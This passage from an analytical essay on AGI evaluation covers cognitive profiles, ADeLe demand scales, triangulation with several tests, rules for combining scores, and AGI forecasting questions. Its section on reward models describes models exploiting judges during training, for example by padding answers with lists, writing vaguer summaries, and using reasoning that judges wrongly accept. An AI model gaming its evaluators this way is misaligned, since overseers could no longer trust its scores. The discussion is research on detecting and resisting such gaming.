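2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and are otherwise representative of the population. They should get the same instructions and the same tools as the system.
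3. For each faculty, calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its *cognitive profile*.

The human sample is an improvement on a pass mark that researchers choose themselves, because it will show whether the typical adult fails a given question, such as one about Napoleon.

Percentages like these can mislead, though. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, but by that standard most people do too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one tend to do well on others, so the true share would be higher, but still a minority. A system above the median on all ten would be more evenly capable than the typical adult.

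Burnell and colleagues don't add the faculties up or set a score at which a system becomes AGI. They say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures everything people can do. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users get all of them anyway. They concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. A test of memory for historical events, for example, would only measure search ability in a system that can search the internet. They let the designers of each test decide such cases, provided that people get the same help.

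Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what counts when testing memory. They regard the split between short-term and long-term memory as a fact about human brains that may not apply to machines. They would measure only how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long, so a model with well-organised notes could get a high score.

The framework is still a plan. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published describe three imaginary systems, and they say that tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five of the abilities.

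### Rating what each question demands

The two batteries start with abilities and then look for tests of them. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead start with questions from existing benchmarks and rate what each one requires. They call the collection of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026.

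ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and two are for other things that make a question harder. Of these last two, *atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in a textbook, and *volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten easy sums that count only if all ten are right rate higher on volume than one easy sum, but they require no more mathematical ability. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

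Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and three example questions for every level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 on the scale for understanding other minds but level 0 on the scale for working with numbers.

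Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales would have taken people too long, so GPT-4o did it. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample, discussed their differences and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider 0.7 good.

Zhou and colleagues then measure a model's abilities. For knowledge of natural science, they take the questions that require level 3 natural science and no more than level 3 of any other ability, and count how many the model gets right. Without the limit on other abilities, a model might fail a chemistry question because of the algebra. They repeat this for the other levels and fit a curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science.

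A model's ability score on ADeLe doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. If the testers had added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each difficulty level, and so its ability score, would have stayed the same. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, the score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, because ADeLe's scales are fixed.

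The ratings can also reveal duplicate tests in a battery. TempReason, TimeQA and MenatQA are presented as tests of reasoning about time, but by Zhou and colleagues' criteria, all three mainly distinguish levels of everyday knowledge. A battery that used all three to test reasoning would measure roughly the same thing three times, and might not measure reasoning at all. The criteria include cut-offs that Zhou and colleagues chose, so a benchmark just below a cut-off may not be much worse than one just above it.

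### Predicting success on new tasks

If you know what a question requires and what a model can do, you can estimate whether the model will succeed. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a small reasoning model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its abilities were 4.5 for working with numbers, 4.3 for logic and 4.2 for finding general rules. Its results on four benchmarks differed widely, although the developers of all four present them as tests of reasoning:

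| Benchmark | What the questions require | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Levels 2, 1 and 0 on those three scales in a typical question | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Around level 4, and sometimes 5 | 13.3% |

The profile explains both the first result, which on its own might suggest that the model can reason, and the last, which might suggest that it can't. Although GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, the model did slightly worse on it because it didn't know some of the science it needed.

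To make precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each of 15 language models. Each program was trained on the ratings of many questions and whether the model had answered them correctly, then estimated the model's chance of success on other questions. The figures below show how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%.

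| Questions to predict | Correct order |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training | 81% |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of the training | 75% |

These figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate language models. On familiar tasks, a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of the questions did as well as the simpler program, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics chip for each model tested, compared with four seconds on an ordinary processor. On unfamiliar tasks it did worse, scoring 79%. The simpler program's probabilities were also realistic. When it gave a group of familiar questions a 70% chance of success, the model being tested typically got about 70% of them right.

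This is stronger evidence than either of the other frameworks has so far, because the predictions could have failed. But it comes from text-only questions and from models no newer than OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's small reasoning models. Few questions were at level 5, and the best of those models already got some of them right. For the reasoning models, accuracy fell more on unfamiliar benchmarks than for most of the others. Testing today's models would require harder questions and a longer scale.

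Accurate predictions don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to 18 separate abilities. Guessing, length and familiarity account for a good part of what the program predicts. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues reported that six of the dimensions were enough for comparably good predictions, but in the 2026 version they wrote that no smaller set or rival list came close to the full one in predictive or explanatory power. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the project, has since said that the initial choice of list is "not that relevant" as long as researchers test how well it predicts.

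### Human abilities and machine abilities

Psychologists separated the CHC abilities by studying how people differ. The main objection to using them for AI is that machines may differ in other ways. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a useful test for people because it is hard, and those who do it well tend to reason well too. But a short computer program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. Zhou and colleagues make a related point in a 2025 paper, saying that concepts such as working memory and processing speed are "not very insightful for AI systems". Those two account for 20 of the 100 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

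The ADeLe Team argues that running the psychologists' analysis on AI models instead of people won't solve this problem well, because the analysis needs a stable population and a wide range of tests. Human abilities have kept much the same structure for decades, while the set of leading AI models changes every few months. The analysis also finds an ability only if some systems have more of it than others. If every model of 2025 had scored zero for storing memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, it would have found no such ability, even though its absence was among the most important facts about those models. According to the ADeLe Team, three attempts to find the structure of language models' abilities produced one, two and three factors.

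Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with humans. They also test narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one can't mask a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues concede more. They think that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines and that machines will probably develop abilities with no human equivalent, as some already have by sensing distance with lasers. They therefore describe each faculty by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so, and plan to revise the list of faculties as they learn more. They also say that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

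These replies are a convincing defense of the list of abilities, at least for anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people. A machine that can do what an educated adult can must be able to remember last week's meeting, even if machines don't differ from one another in this ability. People who define AGI by economic output have less reason to accept the list, since a system might earn a lot of money without some of the abilities on it.

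The replies are less convincing about the tests. A psychologist can use a short test because the abilities it leaves out usually accompany those it measures. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar assumption when they give full marks for science after two subjects out of three. A student with top grades in physics and chemistry almost certainly knows that plants need light, but a model trained on those two exams might not. Testers would have to ask the model biology questions that they could skip with a person. A battery for machines therefore needs more tests than the human theory suggests, at least until researchers know which abilities go together in machines.

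Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they don't assume that any two abilities go together. They still chose concepts that people understand, and their volume scale depends on how long a person would take. But they can check whether a scale suits machines by testing whether models fail more often as the level rises. Success fell steeply on some scales, such as attention, but more gently on knowledge of social science, so a question's level on that scale predicts less well whether a model will get it right.

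## Why several tests are harder to game than one, and when they are not

A battery needs many tests because general intelligence includes many abilities. Extra tests can also make a misleading score less likely, since a trick that works on one test may fail on another. They help less when the tests go wrong in the same way, and twenty tests with the same weakness can be as easy to fool as one.

### Triangulation

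Surveyors use triangulation to find the distance to a place they can't reach, by sighting it from two other points and using the geometry of triangles. Researchers borrowed the word for drawing a conclusion from several methods whose likely errors differ. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out rules for using it to study the causes of disease, where a decisive experiment is often impossible or unethical. The methods must address the same question, and their main biases must be unrelated. Researchers should also name each bias and, where they can, say which way it would push the result.

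Suppose researchers suspect that a habit causes bowel cancer. They ask patients and healthy people about the habit and compare their answers. Patients tend to over-report habits they think may have made them ill, so this comparison probably exaggerates the link. The researchers could also compare bowel cancer patients with people who have other cancers, who are just as likely to over-report. But if the habit causes those cancers too, this comparison will understate the link. If both comparisons show a link, over-reporting is no longer a good explanation.

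Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they share a bias. Drugs called statins lower a type of cholesterol, so doctors can use statin trials to estimate how that cholesterol affects heart disease. The estimate will be wrong if statins also affect the heart in some other way. That other effect would probably also distort a study of people born with gene variants that act like statins, so Lawlor and colleagues would not count the two methods as triangulation. They also exclude running several statistical methods on one set of data, because mistakes in the data affect every method. The equivalent in AI would be to mark a model's answers to one set of leaked questions in five ways and count the results as five tests.

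Disagreement between AI tests can also be useful, because it may show that one of them is faulty or that they measure slightly different things. Lawlor and colleagues review a medical example, a paper by Ference and colleagues that compared three kinds of evidence on blood pressure and heart disease: drug trials, studies that followed people over time, and genetic studies. All three found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk, but the genetic studies found the largest effect. The known biases would have exaggerated the effect in the other two, so they couldn't explain why the genetic studies found the largest one. A better explanation was that the trials lasted about five years on average and the follow-up studies about 13, whereas genes affect a person's blood pressure for life.

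*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* advises researchers to choose complementary methods before they start. An AI tester could do this by listing the ways a system might pass the first test without having the ability it is meant to measure, then looking for a second test on which none of them would work. For example, a model might do well on a multiple-choice test of planning by ruling out obviously wrong answers. It could not do that if asked to write a hospital's shift rota from scratch.

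### How much several tests help

The model S = T + E, in which a score is ability plus error, can show how much several tests help. Suppose that a system takes m tests of the same ability and the tester averages the scores. The ability T is the same each time, but the errors differ and partly cancel. If each test's error has variance σ² and the errors on any two tests have correlation r, then:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m

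If five tests each have an error variance of 100, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of r, the variance of the total error is 500 plus 100r for each of the 20 ordered pairs of tests. Dividing by 5² gives the variance of the average error. With uncorrelated errors, it is 500 ÷ 25, or 20. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1,500 ÷ 25, or 60. With a correlation of 1, it is 2,500 ÷ 25, or 100, the same as for a single test.

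The next table again assumes that ability has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. It shows how much of a high scorer's lead over the average system is error, and what ability to expect from a system whose scores average 80.

| Tests | Correlation between errors | Share of the lead due to error | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50% | 65 |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 70 |
| 5 | 0 | 17% | 75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 69 |
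| 20 | 0.5 | 34% | 70 |

The average of two tests with unrelated errors is slightly more accurate than the average of 20 tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more of the correlated tests would never beat the pair, because averaging cannot remove the part of the error that the tests share. If the errors have a positive correlation of r, averaging any number of tests is never more accurate than averaging 1 ÷ r independent ones. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions have a negative correlation and cancel faster. Two tests whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are as accurate together as four independent tests.

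Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors are among AI judges, which are language models used to grade other models' work. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, which would probably not have happened even once if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Some pairs are hard for everyone, but Kohli estimated that this explained only a small part of the panel's disappointing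 result.

Kearns hopes that many flawed benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability "simply by the law of large numbers". That should work for flaws that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as mistakes in an answer key, but it won't work for shared flaws, such as questions from websites that every developer uses for training.

Testers can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose a model scores ten points higher than expected on all five tests. The scores would be the same whether its ability was ten points higher or every test overstated it by ten points. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for panels of AI judges. Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Kohli could measure the shared errors only because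 people had labelled every pair of sentences.

### The cost of gaming

So far the model has treated errors in the scores as chance, but a developer can also create them. A company that trains its AI system on practice questions for all five tests can raise all five errors together, even if they were unrelated before. The 17% in the table would then be far too low.

Whether a company gains by gaming the tests depends on the cost. Suppose it would cost $100 million to build a model that is actually good at bookkeeping, and $15 million to game any one bookkeeping test. Gaming five tests would cost $75 million, so a company that only wanted the score would game them. Gaming eight would cost $120 million, so building the ability would be cheaper. But if a single set of practice material costing $30 million raised the score on all eight, gaming would be cheaper again.

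The number of tests therefore matters less than the cheapest way to game all of them together. A portfolio resists deliberate gaming only if that costs more than acquiring the ability, or more than a high score is worth. (This assumes that a system has to do well on every test. If only the average counts, a company can skip the tests that are most expensive to game.)

AGI is a difficult case because there may be no known way to build some of the required abilities, whatever the budget. A company could then raise its scores on tests of those abilities only by gaming them, and the only obstacle would be how hard the tests are to game. Gaming can also become easier, as it did for ARC's grid puzzles once models could generate their own practice material.

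A company may also put its effort into some abilities and neglect others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed how a worker divides effort when an employer can measure only some of the work. In one example, a homeowner hires a builder and can easily check whether the job is finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If working on speed is as tiring as working on detail, any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed pay better, so the builder in the model spends every hour on it. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the homeowner should pay a flat fee. The builder will still do some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point.

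Their general result is that the harder it is to measure performance on one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. Scores that help sell a model work like the builder's bonus. If a portfolio tests mathematics and coding but not long-term memory, developers have a reason to move researchers away from memory. Adding a good memory test corrects this, but if models can pass the test by searching a transcript, developers have a reason to work on transcript search instead.

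Real companies are less extreme than the builder in the model, since they also want customers to come back. But AI testing has a useful equivalent of the flat fee, a test whose results nobody advertises or rewards. Its scores should stay informative for longer, though they will be less useful to a buyer who wants a public ranking.

### Experiments with reward models

The experiments closest to gaming a portfolio of tests involve *reward models*, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use a reward model to score a language model's answers, and train the language model to raise those scores. After enough training, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and they have tried to prevent it by using several reward models together, known as an *ensemble*.

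Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same data, each with a different random starting point. A much larger model stood in for human opinion. People often disagree about which answer is better, so in some experiments they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the data. They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each question and picked the one with the best marks, combining the five marks in three ways:

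- *The average.* With mislabelled data, picking from more and more answers eventually led to worse ones, because one badly mistaken examiner can pull up the average.
- *The lowest mark.* The decline did not occur. An answer has to fool all five examiners to win.
- *The average, minus a penalty for disagreement.* This also prevented the decline.

With mislabelled data, the final answers chosen by the ensembles scored up to about 75% higher than those chosen by a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model itself instead of picking from its answers, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Stopping it also required a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

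These results were encouraging, but the larger model's opinion is only a substitute for what people want. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used data from human raters and got more mixed results. They varied how much the examiners had in common. In some ensembles, the five members had shared their *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and differed only in the later training on ratings. In others, each member had gone through its own pretraining. On a task where the language model summarised online posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same language model:

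| Examiner | Chosen summary preferred |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90% |

More varied examiners did better, as the formula predicts, but they still shared some mistakes, and training exploited them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose from about 8% in the original data to roughly 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble scored these habits highly, so combining their scores didn't help.

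Later experiments showed the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems by rewarding it when an AI judge rated its solutions as correct. The model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Averaging the verdicts of four models from different developers made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

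Afrin and Shihab had panels of judges pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. A panel of five overrated the winning answer by much less than a single judge did, but picked a correct answer only about 2.8 percentage points more often. The model writing the answers got only 3% of them right, so a stronger one might have given the panel more correct answers to choose from.

Ensembles designed to save computing power may make the problem worse. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the members share most of one network. Based on Eisenstein and colleagues' results, these members will probably make similar mistakes.

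A portfolio of AGI tests should be harder to game than these ensembles were. It can be much more varied than five reward models built from the same data, and developers usually can't run it thousands of times a day during training, as they can with a reward model. But developers have months or years to study the tests, and people are better than a training algorithm at working out what several tests have in common.

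### Design choices and what they cost

A tester can make gaming harder by testing the same ability in several formats. A company that has trained its model on multiple-choice accounting questions then has to train it on receipts, spreadsheets and phone calls too. But each format takes time to build, and people may have to grade the open-ended ones by hand. A new format can also introduce an irrelevant obstacle. For example, a model that can do the accounting may fail because it can't read the handwriting on a receipt.

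Secret questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, and so do newly written ones until they leak. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found serious faults even in tasks that experts had reviewed. New questions may differ in difficulty from the old ones, which makes results harder to compare. ARC Prize found that secrecy helps little when a company trains its model on millions of similar questions.

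In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng goes further and proposes not choosing the test in advance. He argues that AI teams end up tuning their models to any published set of questions, at least indirectly. In his proposed Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs a work task that lasts several days and can be done on a computer with internet access. For example, the judge might train the system as a call centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

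Since the company doesn't know which job the judge will pick, it has to prepare for all of them, and preparing for every kind of computer work is close to building the general ability. But one job is a small sample. If a system can do 80% of such jobs as well as a skilled person, a judge who picks one at random will pass it 80% of the time. If ten judges each pick a job at random and the system must pass all ten, its chance of passing falls to about 11%. That is a much better test, but it requires ten jobs lasting several days, with skilled people doing the same work for comparison. Different judges would set jobs of different difficulty, so it would be hard to compare this year's systems with last year's. And if many judges choose call centres because Ng mentioned one, companies will train for call centre work.

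Testers could also keep a fixed collection of tests but rotate which ones count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates who don't know which part of a subject an exam will cover have to learn all of it. In the paper's model, a worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the employer announces how much each task pays, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. If the employer decides at random afterwards which task will pay more, a cautious worker does some of both to avoid ending up with very little.

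This fails when the worker doesn't mind taking risks, as may be true of AI companies. Suppose that two tests out of ten will count this year, and a company games five of them. The chance that both tests come from those five is about 22%. A cautious company might not rely on those odds, but one with several models to enter might. Even when the method works, workers want higher pay to put up with the uncertainty, and an AI company that can't tell what will count may refuse to take part. Rotating the tests also makes it harder to follow progress from year to year.

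An *outside criterion*, a result that doesn't depend on the tests, can expose errors that all the tests share, even if it's available for only some questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the judge the correct answer in 1% of its evaluations prevented the late collapse, while adding three extra judges did not. Testers using a portfolio might check a small sample of the systems' work against a firm's real accounts or the results of a laboratory experiment.

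Good outside criteria are often slow and expensive, and some abilities have none. Outside judges also make mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that if testers measure every test against one unreliable judge, that judge's errors look exactly like an error shared by all the tests. Testers can separate the two by using a second judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Such judges may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two outside AI judges on open-ended requests, and the judges' ratings had a correlation of −0.21, so they tended to prefer different answers.

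### A collection of specialists

In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel says that no single litmus test for AGI is meaningful, because general intelligence has many dimensions. That is an argument for using several tests. But he has also noted that a test one researcher thinks captures the essence of AGI may look to another like something a narrow program could game. If every test in a portfolio can be gamed this way, a company could write one narrow program per test, add a switch that sends each question to the right program, and pass them all.

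A collection of specialist programs, such as ones for chess, translation and bookkeeping, would fail at any task outside its list. Testers can exploit this by setting tasks that combine abilities. For example, they could give the system a patient's letter of complaint and the hospital's rota, and ask it to find out who was on duty and write a tactful reply. Ten abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so writing a specialist for each combination soon becomes too much work. Tasks that require learning something new during the test would also be hard for the collection, because nobody could have written a specialist for them beforehand.

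If the company then improves the switch until it can break an unfamiliar task into parts, give each part to a suitable program and combine the results, the system might pass. That might not be a false positive, because working out how to combine skills for a new task is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how a system works inside, and OpenAI's depends on the work it can do. Someone who thinks AGI must be a unified mind will still object, but more tests of what the system can do won't settle that disagreement.

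### A published portfolio is a larger target

If a portfolio's tests and weights are public, a company can treat it as one long test. According to Ederer and colleagues, for example, the magazine U.S. News published its formula for ranking American law schools, which gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to resources. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their typical entrance score, and others created jobs for their own graduates. The ranking used several kinds of evidence, but the schools knew all of them and could influence each one separately.

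This is a serious objection to fixed portfolios, including Hendrycks and colleagues' list if companies start to compete on it. Gaming a larger set of tests still costs more, but as the invented bookkeeping prices showed, it may not cost enough to deter companies. If everything were kept secret, the public would have to trust the testers, and companies could fairly complain about rules they had never seen.

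A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of abilities tested, the scoring rules and some sample questions, but keep the actual questions private. An independent organisation could also hold back a few complete tests and use them only as a check. If a model's portfolio score rises by 20 points and its score on the held-back tests doesn't change, the gain probably came from preparing for the portfolio.

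The held-back tests have to differ from the published ones in more than their questions. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with two outside judges, one trained on the same human ratings as the ensemble and one that was not. Scores from the second judge showed more over-optimisation, so relying on the first would have made the ensembles look better than they were. Held-back tests also become easier to game over time, because companies learn a little about what is being measured each time the organisation announces a result. After enough announcements, they can prepare for those tests as well.

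## How to combine several results into a verdict

Turning the scores from several tests into a single number or a yes-or-no answer requires a rule for combining them. That rule also determines which tests are worth gaming.

Suppose a system scores 90 on tests of nine abilities and 0 on a tenth, long-term memory. Its developer can use practice material to raise any one score by ten points without improving the ability. Here are five ways to report the results:

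| Rule | Before | After gaming memory (0 to 10) | After gaming mathematics (90 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pass every test, with a pass mark of 80 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Profile: report all ten scores | Nine 90s and a 0 | Nine 90s and a 10 | A 100, eight 90s and a 0 |

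With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points on any test raise the result by the same amount, so the developer will game whichever test is easiest and can ignore memory. With the minimum, only gaming the memory test, the system's weakest, raises the result. The geometric mean also directs attention to memory, but the first few points there raise the result so much that a small trick would look like a breakthrough. If the system has to pass every test, gaming helps only if it lifts the memory score to the pass mark of 80.

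A profile has no total score to game, but people will still quote selected results from it, as OpenAI did when it announced the best of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

The right rule depends on how the abilities work together. A translator who cannot read French cannot translate French documents, however well she writes English, so her minimum score describes her better than her average. For a firm with ten unrelated jobs to fill, the average is more informative. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at *most* valuable work, so a system could fail at some of it and still qualify. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, so one permanent gap would disqualify a system. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% on ten abilities, so the choice between the minimum and the average makes no difference, because each reaches 100% only when every score does.

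### A measure of balance

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to the way Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for systems that fall short of 100%. Adding them implies that a strong ability can make up for a missing one. The paper argues that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest one can limit the whole system. It proposes a *generalised mean*:

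M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it would divide by zero, so it is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The paper averages the means for all p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of the mean against p, divided by the width of that interval.

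The next table shows the results for an invented system with two scores, 90 and 10, and for the published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| p | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the whole range | 31.5 | 7 | 24 |

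(The 58 is one point above the sum of the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues now list.) On this measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI rather than over halfway.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 is an artefact of how the paper handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which would make its geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. The geometric mean would be about 39 if the replacement were 1% of full marks, and about 4 if it were a million times smaller than the paper's. The overall average changes less, and would be about 22 instead of 24 without any replacement.

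A strict rule also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the list of abilities, because each additional part is another chance for a zero. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but zero on one of its five parts. When the paper combines those parts with a weighted geometric mean, the score falls to 19%.

The main objection is that a score near zero can hide real progress. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 in mathematics and in reading and writing, yet both models score zero at p = −1 and on the geometric mean. If GPT-5's memory score then rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from a true value of 0 to about 54, which exaggerates a modest improvement.

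The paper accepts much of this. It calls the strictest settings "excessively punitive", which is why it averages over a range, and it recommends publishing the arithmetic mean as well. But the range is also a choice, and averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 44. The paper notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support for 24, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human abilities are different quantities.

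The measure penalises near-zero scores far more than ordinary variation between scores. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on 17 benchmarks ranged from 23 to 95 and averaged about 72, and it scored 67 on the new measure.

### The price of strict rules

Adding tests makes a portfolio harder to game, but requiring a system to pass all of them also makes it more likely that a qualified system will fail. If each test wrongly fails a qualified system 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, that system has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing all of ten tests and about a 36% chance of passing all of 20.

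The obvious remedy is to let a system fail one test. The table compares this with allowing a retake, both for a qualified system and for one that completely lacks one of the ten abilities. The unqualified system wrongly passes the test of its missing ability 5% of the time, and does as well as the qualified system on the other tests.

| Rule | Qualified system passes | System missing one ability passes |
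|---|---|---|
| Pass all ten | 60% | 3% |
| Pass at least nine | 91% | 65% |
| Pass all ten, with one retake of each failed test | 98% | 10% |

If a system can fail one test and still pass overall, most qualified systems will pass, but so will most systems that completely lack one of the tested abilities. Retakes work much better. They have to use new questions, and testers should set the number in advance so that developers can't keep retrying until they get lucky. Retakes help only when the first failure was bad luck. A model that failed because its harness discarded its reasoning will probably fail again.

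### Two pass rules in use

The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users when the first general AI system will be announced. The question needs a rule that can settle it, and the site chose a pass-every-test rule with four conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the first three as they stood in February 2026. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask it, using text, images and audio
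- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects

The fourth condition is a programming test.

The third condition has its own combining rule, which differs between copies of the question. The February version requires only the average. A system could score 95% in 54 subjects and zero in the other three, and still average 90%. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, also requires at least 75% in every subject, which would exclude that system. Requiring both a minimum and an average is a sensible compromise, because it stops developers from neglecting any subject without failing a system for scoring 85% in one.

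The rule is strict about the number of tests, but a single success is enough to pass the Turing test or the assembly test. A developer could therefore try many times and publicise the best attempt, as some companies did with private versions on Chatbot Arena.

Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. One condition is that the system must score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten, so even a perfect score might not meet the condition, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check.

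Both questions were still open in late October 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. In February, the estimate for general AI had been April 2033. These dates forecast when a system will meet the listed conditions, so someone who thinks robotics has nothing to do with AGI could reasonably expect AGI much earlier.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose a more forgiving rule when they made a bet at the end of 2024. Their bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

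Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game within hours. Three others require work good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Brundage can win even if AI fails two tasks, but AI must then succeed at one of those three. Almost nobody could do that, so a system could match a well-educated adult in every respect and Brundage would still lose the bet. The criteria come partly from Marcus's proposals for intelligence on a par with leading humans, which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

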